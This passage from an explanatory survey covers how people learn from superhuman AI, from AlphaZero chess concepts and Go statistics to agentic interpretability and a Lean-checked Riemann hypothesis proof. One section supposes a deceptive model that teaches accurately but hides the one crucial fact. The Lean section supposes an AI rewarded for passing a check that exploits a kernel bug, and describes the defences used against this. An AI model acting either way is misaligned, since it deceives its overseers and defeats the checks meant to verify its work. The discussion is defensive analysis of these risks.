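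3. **12...Ng4.** Black's other knight jumps to g4 and opens the diagonal between Black's bishop and White's queen.
4. **13.hxg4 Bxd4 14.Bxd4.** White leaves the queen where it is and takes the knight with a pawn. Black takes the queen, and White takes the bishop.

White has given up a queen, valued at nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. Beginners learn to avoid this trade, but according to Schut and colleagues, White now stands better and would be losing if Black's pawn were still on h7. The rules alone explain part of the difference. Black's king on g8 protects a pawn on h7 but not one on h6. White's capture on g4 has also moved a white pawn off the h column, and White's bishop now points along an open diagonal at h8, the corner beside Black's king.

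A second puzzle for the same concept looks different. White makes a quiet queen move, 21.Qd2. In one continuation, White later sacrifices a pawn by pushing it to b4, in front of White's king. The grandmaster missed this plan too. When he saw it, he called 21.Qd2 "a useful move" but the b4 idea "not natural".

Schut and colleagues say that what the two puzzles have in common is not immediately clear. They suggest that both involve using tactics to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for a long-term advantage, often by improving the placement of White's pieces, but admit that this may miss much of the concept. They also built a graph of how the concept relates to ones that people have labelled, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. Neither the description nor the graph defines the concept, but one grandmaster who studied it went from 0 out of 4 to 2 out of 4. If that gain is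 real, a person can begin to learn a machine's concept before anyone can define it.

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts in the trial, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The preprint describes one concept that the player failed to learn, which is roughly to value space over material. Material is the total value of a side's pieces, and space is the room they have to move in. AlphaZero's solutions to two of the puzzles, 33.g4 and 18.a4, are pawn advances near the sides of the board. Players learn to count material almost as soon as they learn the rules, so this may be one of the hardest habits to change. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero gives material less weight than people do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other.

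### What the grandmasters may have learned

With so few players, chance could explain much of the result. The PNAS version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and calls the result statistically significant. A standard error estimates how far an average may be off by chance, and this one looks too small. With eight rises, three ties and two falls adding up to a net gain of eleven puzzles, the standard error cannot be below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, rather than the seven implied by the published figures. This is still evidence of an improvement, but it is much weaker. Elsewhere, the paper describes the trial more cautiously as a proof of concept and says that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

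The puzzles before and after the lesson also differed. Schut and colleagues assigned them to the two phases at random, so neither set should be systematically easier. But with four puzzles per concept in each phase, an uneven draw could easily change a score by one, which is all Grandmaster 4 gained. Schut and colleagues name overthinking as another possible influence on the scores.

The trial's lack of a control group matters more. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, a player may have become more willing to consider ugly or surprising moves, and could then solve more puzzles without having learned any particular concept. The PNAS version raises this possibility, which the preprint did not, and argues that players at this level already look for hidden ideas routinely, so a few strange examples should influence them less than they would an amateur. This is plausible, but Grandmaster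 1 had just missed all twelve such ideas. To test for this effect, a second group of grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same final test. The student networks had a comparison of this kind, and it showed that part of their improvement was general.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* questions whether the grandmasters lacked the concepts. Strong players already know about provoking a weakness, and Schut and colleagues agree that this idea is not new. The post compares the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn on h6 and on h7. The two positions are nearly identical, but White has the advantage in one and Black is much better in the other. To choose 9.Bg5 for AlphaZero's reason, a player has to see the sacrifice on move 13 and correctly judge the position after it. A grandmaster who misses the sacrifice may understand the idea but calculate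 less well than AlphaZero.

This objection explains the low scores in phase 1 better than the higher ones in phase 3, since nobody becomes much better at calculating in an hour. But a player who has become more willing to look at strange moves will spend more of their time calculating them. Together, the two explanations could account for the whole result. Because both are possible, the study supports only its weaker claim, that people can learn new ways to combine and apply ideas they already have. Schut and colleagues count these new ways as part of M − H.

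Players scored a point for matching AlphaZero's move, so a grandmaster who found a different good plan would have scored nothing. AlphaZero is far stronger than any person, so its move will usually be better, and the marking rule reduces the credit for lucky guesses. People also play to beat opponents who get tired and run short of time, while AlphaZero's training rewarded the best move regardless of the opponent. The trial did not measure whether the players won more games afterwards or remembered the ideas a month later.

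The four grandmasters probably did learn something from AlphaZero, but the trial doesn't show whether they learned these concepts or a general lesson about how AlphaZero plays. Either way, it took about five hours from each of four world-class players to raise scores on eight concepts, all from a program that plays one board game. This is not encouraging for the owners of the SmartVault, who would have to learn everything that might matter to a theft. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more deeply if they had unlimited time, or if they could try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies.

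Other researchers cannot fully repeat the study because AlphaZero's code and games belong to Google DeepMind and the players' individual answers are private, though all the puzzles from the trial are public. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies the search for concepts to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. The paper's code is public. Later work has sometimes left out the caution, as when *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes the 2025 paper simply as having identified machine-specific concepts that people can learn.

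### Looking for new knowledge inside scientific models

The same approach would be far more valuable in science than in chess. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that if an AI system outperforms the tools people have designed in some field, it probably represents something about the world that people do not yet know. Most attempts to extract such knowledge have so far been in biology, because researchers have trained large *foundation models* on DNA, proteins and cells. These are general-purpose models that others can adapt to many tasks.

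Goodfire, an interpretability company listed among the affiliations on the PNAS paper, studied a model called Pleiades in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. Pleiades has 7 billion weights, and the company Prima Mente trained it on human DNA, including *cell-free DNA*, the short fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people by their blood samples, and Goodfire wanted to know how the model did this.

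They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few *features* from a long list. A feature works much like a concept vector, and researchers work out what it represents by checking when it appears. Nine features accounted for most of the model's performance, and all nine tracked the length of the DNA fragments. Goodfire had expected the main signal to be methylation, a chemical marking on DNA that earlier research had linked to Alzheimer's. Cancer researchers already study fragment length, but nobody had explored it systematically for Alzheimer's.

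Goodfire then tested the idea without the big model. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in data from 81 people. They then used a simple statistical formula based on those 11 to classify a separate group of 25 people. The formula's score, the *AUROC*, is the chance that it rates a random patient as more likely to have the disease than a random healthy person, so guessing gives 0.5.

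| Measures used | AUROC in 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

On another company page, Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The intervals are too wide to support such a large claim, and they overlap so much that data from 25 people cannot settle whether fragment length works better than methylation. Goodfire also acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease, or may only correlate with another difference between patients and healthy people, such as how the samples were collected. Prima Mente and Goodfire are now testing the result in larger groups.

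The Alzheimer's case is nearly the reverse of the chess study, in which researchers found concepts that nobody can define and showed that players improved after studying examples. The Alzheimer's finding fits into one sentence, and any biologist can understand it immediately because fragment length is a familiar quantity. Only the link to Alzheimer's was new, and researchers can test it with ordinary experiments, without lessons from the model.

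In other biological models, the same tools have mostly recovered what people already knew. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Ihor Kendiukhov, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to Geneformer and scGPT, two models trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched entries in databases of known biology. The rest could in principle contain discoveries. But biologists would most like to learn which genes control which others, and there was little sign that the models had learned this. Even in a check with data from several tissues, only 5 of 48 gene-controlling proteins gave a positive result. A companion paper, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), compared the models' internal links with experiments that reduce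 the activity of genes. The links gave the right direction of the effect 56.4% of the time, little better than the 50% expected by chance. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together, but not which genes cause others to change.

A feature with a clear label can also be unreliable. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, has a feature that its developers linked to *prophages*, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for detecting prophages, tested the feature on new genomes. In some, the feature identified the viral regions cleanly. In others, it produced noise or responded to the wrong places. Its average score was 0.636, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on the same model.

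In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) trace these disappointments to one cause: interpretability explains the model, which may be wrong about the world or right for reasons that do not generalise. One of their examples is a study by Vafa and colleagues, who trained models on planetary orbits. The models predicted the orbits accurately, but probing showed that they had not learned Newton's laws. Someone who learned everything in such a model could predict a planet's position but would have no theory of gravity.

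Chess players largely avoid the problem of checking whether a model's concepts match reality, because the rules of chess are completely known and AlphaZero wins with its ideas. A player who learns to think as AlphaZero does has therefore learned something true about chess. A biologist who extracts a concept from a model of cells still has to test in the laboratory whether cells work that way. Posner and colleagues doubt that better tools for interpreting trained models will be enough, and propose changing the training so that models organise what they learn around reusable mechanisms from the start.

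## Teaching by explanation and conversation: Go players, logic tasks and dialogue

Schut and colleagues had to find concepts in AlphaZero's activations before they could teach those concepts to people. Professional Go players have learned from stronger programs since 2016 without this step, by studying the programs' moves and working out the ideas themselves. Records of professional games go back decades, so researchers can measure how the players' moves have changed.

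### Better moves after AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They had a superhuman program choose its own move in each position, then compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the move the player made. An earlier study, Shin, Kim and Kim's *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives the comparison as a formula:

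Δ = V(position after the program's move) − V(position after the player's move)

V is the program's estimate of the player's chance of winning. If the program's move would give the player a 54% chance and the player's own move gives 51%, Δ is 3 percentage points. A smaller Δ means a better decision.

In the 2023 study, the quality of decisions rose by about 0.6 points after superhuman programs appeared. A professional makes about a hundred moves in a game, so small losses add up. The researchers counted a move as novel if no earlier recorded game contained the same sequence of moves. Novel moves became more common, and their quality rose by about a further 0.5 points. Treacy (2025) reports in *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* that a separate study of nearly 750,000 moves also found better decisions.

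### Seeing moves and seeing evaluations

Players gained access to superhuman Go in two stages. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, and for the next year and a half players could mostly only study the moves that AlphaGo and its successors had made. In October 2017, volunteers released Leela Zero, an open-source program that players could run themselves. For any position, it showed candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and a predicted continuation of the game.

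The 2021 study used this gap to test which kind of information helped. It covered 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020, with an average Δ of 3.52 points. Δ barely changed after AlphaGo's victory, then clearly fell after the release of Leela Zero. Almost all of the improvement came in each player's first 50 moves, and players did no better than before from move 51 to move 140.

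Players in military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and professional players had neither the time nor the computers to study with AI while serving. Their Δ stayed roughly flat throughout. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a preprint of the same research, reports that players with access to AI improved relative to those in service by 0.076 points after AlphaGo, which is not statistically significant, and by 0.278 points after Leela Zero.

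Shin and colleagues conclude that people learn from an AI system's reasoning rather than from its actions alone. The timing supports them, but the comparison with soldiers is confounded. Players on a military base also miss training sessions with colleagues who have been using the software, so the study measures access to that community as well as to the software. Besides showing its evaluations, Leela Zero let players analyze any position they entered, thousands of times over, whereas AlphaGo had left a limited set of games.

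Calling what Leela Zero showed "reasoning" also overstates it. A player who learns that one move wins 52% of the time and another 47% knows which is better and by how much, but not why. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) write in *The dual edges of AI* that the same kind of software cannot explain why one sequence is better than another. A combination of evaluations, expected continuations and unlimited practice probably helped the players. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero also saw whole lines of play, not just single moves.

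### What the players took from the programs

An improvement only in the opening could come from memorising moves, because Go openings repeat from game to game while later positions hardly ever do. Shin, Kim and their co-authors tested for memorisation in the 2023 study, but they favour the explanation that superhuman programs encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

Choi and colleagues found signs of both. They studied *joseki*, the standard exchanges in the corners of the board, and defined a joseki as the first eight alternating moves in a quarter of the board. Their data cover nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They date the arrival of public AI tools to February 2017, when an earlier program named Leela came out.

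| | Before public AI tools | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most popular pattern of the AI era | About 0% | Up to 18.7% |
| Combined share of the four most popular patterns each year | 8–13% | Up to 37% |
| Concentration index | About 0.005 | About 0.05 |

The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares of all the patterns. It would be 0.005 for 200 equally used patterns and 0.05 for 20. Professional openings have therefore become about as concentrated as if nine-tenths of the patterns had disappeared.

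This fits with the rise in novel moves, because a sequence is new only once, and if the programs rate it highly, hundreds of players soon adopt it. The new patterns seem to be better because they leave the two sides more evenly balanced, which is the purpose of a joseki. Players also now spend less time on these exchanges and more on the later stages, where they cannot prepare with a program.

The strongest players changed their play most. By 2021, the ten most popular patterns made up 66.8% of those played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues think it takes great skill to make sense of a recommendation given without a reason. They add that the best players had no stronger human to learn from, so they had more to gain from a program. The figures fit both explanations, and they don't show that a player who adopts a pattern understands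 it.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026), Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues looked beyond the opening and studied how much the parts of a board depend on one another. They added stones at random to positions from professional games and used the program KataGo to estimate how each addition changed the likely ownership of every group of stones and every disputed area. Groups and areas whose ownership changes together are linked, with stronger links between those that lie close together. The researchers summarise the network by its *spectral radius*, which grows as more of its parts become strongly linked. It is 0.3 for two groups joined by a link of strength 0.3, and 0.6 for three groups all linked to one another at that strength. When the spectral radius is high, a single move can affect several fights at once.

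Among professionals, this number stayed fairly steady from 1980 to 2007. It started to climb after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed above its old level. Professionals are now close to Leela Zero on this measure. No program could beat a top professional until AlphaGo, so the early part of the rise is hard to attribute to superhuman teachers, although the paper's title credits AI. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the climb began soon after a new generation of programs such as Crazy Stone appeared.

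Beginners score higher than masters because they start fights they cannot control, so a high number is not in itself a sign of skill. Professionals also make more errors as the fights accumulate, while the programs' error rates seem to stay low. But if players now choose harder positions, the flat Δ after move 50 may hide some progress, because playing a harder position as accurately as an easier one is an improvement.

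### Learning from demonstrations alone

Nobody assigned Go professionals at random to learn from AI, so studies of their games can't fully separate AI's influence from other changes. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, ran a controlled experiment with a much simpler task. Their 1,155 participants made ten moves through a network of linked positions, and each move could lose them up to 50 points or gain them up to 400. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400 points. People rarely find this strategy because they tend to avoid losses. A learning program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

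The researchers set up 30 chains of five generations, with eight players in each generation. In 15 of the chains, three of the eight players in the first generation were machines. Everyone in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and picked one to learn from. They watched that player's moves, copied them, tried the same network themselves and received feedback, but nobody explained anything to them.

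Only one of the 600 people in the all-human chains discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 chains with machines, people were still using it in the last generation, four generations after the machines. It died out in the other six. In each generation of the chains with machines, about 30% to 50% of people mentioned deliberately accepting losses in written descriptions of their approach.

So demonstrations can be enough, although AlphaGo's moves taught professionals little. The difference is probably in what there was to learn. "Accept losses early" is a single sentence whose benefit shows within ten moves, while the benefit of a Go move may appear a hundred moves later, for reasons that depend on the rest of the board. Brinkmann and colleagues argue that a machine's discovery will last among people only if it is hard for them to find unaided, easy to learn and pass on, and visibly better.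 They cite AlphaFold as a system whose discoveries people have not been able to learn, since its predictions have not given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

### An explanation system that did not help

If a strategy is hard to pick up from examples, a machine could explain it in words. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) presents LENS, a system built to do this. The title refers to a standard the AI researcher Donald Michie set in 1988, under which a system must teach people what it has learned, and they must then perform better than people who studied without its help.

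LENS works in three stages:

1. **Learning.** A program called Hopper looks for explicit logical rules that fit a set of examples. In the main test, it learned how to find a faulty component, or gate, in an electrical circuit.
2. **Explaining.** Two language models that specialise in code translate the rules into plain sentences. A general-purpose model then combines their translations into one explanation.
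3. **Scoring.** Three language models grade the explanations, and people choose from the top quarter.

The grading models preferred these explanations to templates that experts had written in earlier studies. But the grading models were not reliable enough to use alone. One explanation from a model working without LENS taught a method that fails on many circuits, and the three grading models still gave it scores of 6, 8 and 9.

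Hopper's strategy is to choose the test that divides the suspect gates most evenly. If p is the share of suspects in the smaller group, the test is expected to yield this much information, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information. A split of two and six gives 0.81 bits, and a split of one and seven gives 0.54.

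Ai and colleagues recruited 100 people online and excluded 17 who averaged more than a minute per question. Everyone took the same three short lessons on circuits, with visual feedback on their answers. One group of 58 also read the LENS explanations and saw extra highlighting, while a control group of 25 did not. Everyone then chose the first test to run in each of 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, five about finding a blockage in water pipes and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The pipe and list problems tested whether people could apply the strategy in a new setting.

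The explanations made no significant difference in any of the three (p = 0.13 for circuits, 0.47 for pipes and 0.15 for lists). Both groups together did much better than random guessing, so people had learned from the lessons. Ai and colleagues suggest that the task was easy enough to learn without explanations, or that the explanations were so long that reading them took more effort than solving the problem.

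Both reasons are plausible. The explanation for the third lesson, for example, uses four named tools and a five-step procedure to convey "choose the test that splits the gates most evenly". However, the control group had only 25 people, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

One of the chosen explanations also seems to be wrong, which the paper does not mention. Participants learned that if supplying power at a test point lights the bulb, every gate between that point and the bulb must work. According to the explanation for the second lesson, a gate that receives power from both the test point and elsewhere could still be faulty. But a faulty gate passes no current, so the bulb could not have lit. Anyone who followed the explanation carefully would have continued to suspect some working gates.

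Machine-made explanations can still help. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022), people with no programming background learned an efficient way to sort objects. They did better when they first learned to merge two sorted groups, and explanations of the rules a machine had learned helped them improve their strategies further. The same group had earlier found, in a study of a simple game, that explanations could help or harm. The researchers propose that an explanation helps only if it falls within a *cognitive window*, meaning that it is short enough to take in and its rules are easy enough to carry out in one's head.

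### Choosing examples for a particular learner

Everyone in the LENS group read the same text, whatever they already knew. A good teacher would have moved on once a reader understood the idea. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017), from OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, describes an early system that adapts to its student. It uses two neural networks, a teacher that is given a concept and a student that has to guess the concept from the teacher's examples. At each step, the teacher receives the student's latest guess and picks the next example.

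When the researchers trained the teacher and student networks together, the student learned quickly, but the teacher's examples meant nothing to people. Training rewarded correct guesses, which the networks could produce using any private code. OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* illustrates the problem with a teacher that conveys "dog" by showing llamas and motorcycles.

The solution was to train them one at a time. The student first learns from random examples of each concept, so it comes to associate pictures of dogs with "dog". The researchers then freeze the student and train the teacher to choose the most helpful examples for it. In one task, the concept is a rectangle and the examples are points inside it. A student trained on random points learns to guess rectangles that contain every point it has seen, so the teacher does best by showing two opposite corners,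 as human teachers tend to do. To teach "red", the teacher shows a large red square without a border and then a small red circle with a border, which have only their colour in common.

The teacher's examples also helped people, as online participants who saw them guessed the concept correctly more often than those who saw random examples. But getting interpretable examples depended on keeping the student fixed. When Milli and colleagues trained the student first and then trained both networks together, the examples were no more interpretable than when they trained both together from the start.

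People already had the concepts used in this experiment. To teach someone an unfamiliar concept, a machine would also need information about what that person already understands.

### Agentic interpretability

Language models can now find out what a person knows by asking. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that a model should teach people about itself in conversation. They define *agentic interpretability* by three properties. The model helps without waiting to be asked, for instance by offering a clarification. It teaches over many exchanges. It also keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help them understand the model more accurately.

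They contrast this with *inspective* methods, which examine a network's activations and weights without its participation. The search for concepts in AlphaZero was inspective. They imagine a sequel in which a language-model version of AlphaZero tutors a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with slower, positional play. It introduces one unfamiliar concept, sets puzzles aimed at the gaps in the player's understanding and answers questions. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone but which they can manage with guidance. A tutor that tracks what the player knows could aim for that range.

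Kim and colleagues would test what a person has learned about a model by having them predict its behavior. Suppose a person wants to know what kind of answer a model scores highly, and the model's explanation is that it favors flowery language. The person then predicts how the model will score new answers, and the researchers compare the predictions with the actual scores. If nobody can look up the right answer, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring results instead, such as whether a chess player's rating rises.

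The prediction test guards against explanations that sound right but are wrong, because it compares the person's predictions with the model's behavior rather than with the model's account of itself. This matters even when the model is trying to help. Kim and colleagues accept that models often can't explain their own behavior, much as native speakers can't state the rules of their grammar. They hope that a person's questions and hypothetical cases would help the person and the model work out the explanation together.

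In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde, who also describes interpretability as two-way communication, proposed two ways to teach people the concepts they need to understand an explanation. In *pre-explanation learning*, people study the model's useful concepts before they read an explanation that relies on them. In *mechanistic Socratic explanation*, they learn the concepts through dialogue during the explanation. Studying first would suit a group that needs the same concepts repeatedly, while dialogue suits someone with a single question, who may need only one or two concepts.

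### If the model does not cooperate

The main objection to agentic interpretability is that a deliberately misleading teacher is worse than none. A deceptive model could teach everything accurately except the one fact that mattered, and its understanding of the student would help it choose what to leave out. In the SmartVault, it might teach the owners a great deal about locks but never mention the screen in front of the camera.

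Kim and colleagues largely accept this. They say agentic interpretability may be the wrong tool for a model that deceives people successfully, and that inspective methods may be better for high-stakes work such as looking for hidden goals. They argue for using it anyway because the most advanced models of 2025 did not consistently show severe, overt deception, so people should learn what they can while models mostly cooperate. This is a reasonable argument for learning chess or biology from a model, but it gives little reassurance about safety, because successful deception would not be overt.

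They also suggest combining the two approaches in what they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of the network while the model explained what was changing, much as surgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A lying model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers could see for themselves. This would make deception harder, but only to the extent that the researchers could interpret that evidence without the model's help.

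Testing these ideas will be slow because every learner brings different knowledge and steers the conversation differently. Kim and colleagues suggest that language models could stand in for people while researchers develop the methods. The 2017 experiment suggests that if the teacher and the artificial student are trained together, they may settle on lessons that work only for each other, so the student should stay fixed and the final test should be done with real people.

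*AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that models can now explain the reasoning behind their actions in English, and predicts that this will speed up human learning. Go would be a good game for testing this, since players already improve with software that gives them only numbers and lines of play. Researchers could give half of the players English explanations as well and see whether their play improves more, particularly after move 50.

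## The Riemann hypothesis: a correct proof that people do not yet understand

Professional Go players can trust a program's move without knowing the reason for it, because the program wins. Mathematics offers a stronger guarantee, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose. Mathematicians can therefore be sure of a theorem that none of them can explain. This happened in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

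### What the hypothesis states

The hypothesis is about the *prime numbers*, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except 1 and themselves. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026) starts from the *zeta function*, an endless sum over the whole numbers:

ζ(s) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

For s = 2 the total is about 1.645. In the 18th century, Leonhard Euler noticed that a product with one factor for each prime gives the same answer:

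ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

For s = 2, the first three factors are 4/3, 9/8 and 25/24, which already multiply to about 1.56. Because the two expressions are equal, mathematicians can learn about how the primes are spread among the other numbers by studying the zeta function.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function for *complex numbers*, which have two parts and can be drawn as points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians understand these zeros well. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros have a first part (the *real part*) of exactly ½, so they lie on one vertical line.

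The positions of the zeros determine how far the number of primes can differ from the standard estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 130 too high. There are more than 37 billion primes below a trillion, and if the hypothesis is true, the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Thousands of published results assume that the hypothesis is true, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026).

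### A proof without a paper

Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on the Riemann hypothesis with the company's language model, Claude, from 6 October to 16 November 2026. He released a proof on 20 November. The proof also covers a generalized form of the hypothesis, which concerns primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

Alpöge published no paper, only a four-page note about the work and an archive of Lean code. Maier reports that volunteers who unpacked the archive counted 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines of code and 819,000 theorems and lemmas, but no comments. Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

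Claude had also written a prose version, which Alpöge considered unreadable and withheld. Its first theorem began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either larger or smaller than ½. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

### Four questions about a machine-checked proof

A program can pass Lean's check without proving what its author says it proves, though people often treat the check as conclusive. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, writes about Lean on his blog, Xena. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) set out four questions to ask about such code, especially if an AI system wrote it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement of 21 November, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answers all four for Alpöge's proof.

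**A formal statement may not mean what mathematicians intend.** Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a version in Lean that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Some statements are much harder to read. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

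The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect. Loeffler and Stoll had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof. Number theorists had vetted the statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code, which means they had Lean process every file. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by the afternoon of the release. Compiling millions of lines takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

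Code can redefine a familiar term, so that its last line looks like the Riemann hypothesis but means something easier to prove. To check for this, members of the community made a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Two independent programs confirmed that this statement was identical to the theorem at the end of Alpöge's code.

**Does it exploit a bug in Lean?** Lean uses a small program called the *kernel* to check each step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. The kernel has had at least one bug that could have let a false proof through, and an AI system rewarded for passing the check might find another. The communities ran several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is sound. All the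 checkers worked on an exported list of proof steps, so malicious instructions in the original code could not affect them.

With all four answered, the theorem is true, but nobody has to have understood why. Mathematicians are in this position with the Riemann hypothesis. They have a proof that checks, but they are still looking for an explanation. The same gap can be seen in a much smaller theorem, which says that the first n odd numbers add up to n², as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. To confirm it, a checker needs to verify that the rule works for n = 1 and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². Someone could verify both facts and still think that the squares were a coincidence. Drawing the numbers as dots makes the reason clear, because each odd number forms an L-shaped border that turns one square into the next.

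### What people have understood so far

Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a related theorem about counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov's method uses a polynomial that is zero several times over at every solution, or with high *multiplicity*. A polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero of multiplicity three, there can be at most four solutions.

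Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of multiplicity, but divisibility comes closest. If 1,000 divides a nonzero whole number, that number's size is at least 1,000. The new proof applies this idea to large families of highly symmetrical functions called automorphic forms. It imitates multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one such function into another with different symmetries. Alpöge had found the approach in a simpler setting, and credits Claude with proposing how long the chain should be.

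In outline, the proof has three parts:

1. A chain of m theta lifts produces functions that are unusually small. How small depends on the *remainder*, the error in a particular weighted count of primes.
2. Shifted copies of these functions fill almost all of the space they belong to, which gives an upper limit on a kind of volume.
3. A many-dimensional version of the rule about divisibility gives a lower limit on the same volume.

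The largest term appears in both limits, so it cancels and nobody ever has to calculate it. What is left is an inequality:

m × remainder ≤ error

A longer chain makes the left side larger, which tightens the limit on the remainder, but it also adds an error that grows with m². Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total error is 1,000,000 + m². A chain of 100 lifts limits the remainder to 10,100, a chain of 1,000 limits it to 2,000, and a chain of 10,000 raises the limit back to 10,100. The best length is 1,000, the square root of a million, and the remainder is then at most roughly that size. The Riemann hypothesis requires an error that grows like a square root, and a classical result shows that such an error rules out any zero away from the line.

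Knowing this outline is a long way from understanding the proof. The hard part is showing that the error stays so small, which takes tools from many branches of number theory. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Much of the proof may therefore belong to M − H, which includes new ways of combining familiar ideas.

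Other people have since begun to make the proof easier to follow. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, lists the main efforts up to 30 November:

- Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, rewrote the proof in about 300,000 lines, roughly 58 times fewer than the original, and added a reading guide.
- Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems in writing a 265-page explanation of the original, then published a 45-page outline of the shortened proof.
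- Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University used Claude to draft a 73-page account, which lists the steps it still takes on trust.
- Bartosz Naskręcki built an interactive map of the argument that links to individual lines of the Lean code.

Mathematicians are eager for explanations of the proof. On 1 December, hundreds of them crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Maier wrote in late November that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

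### Proof digestion

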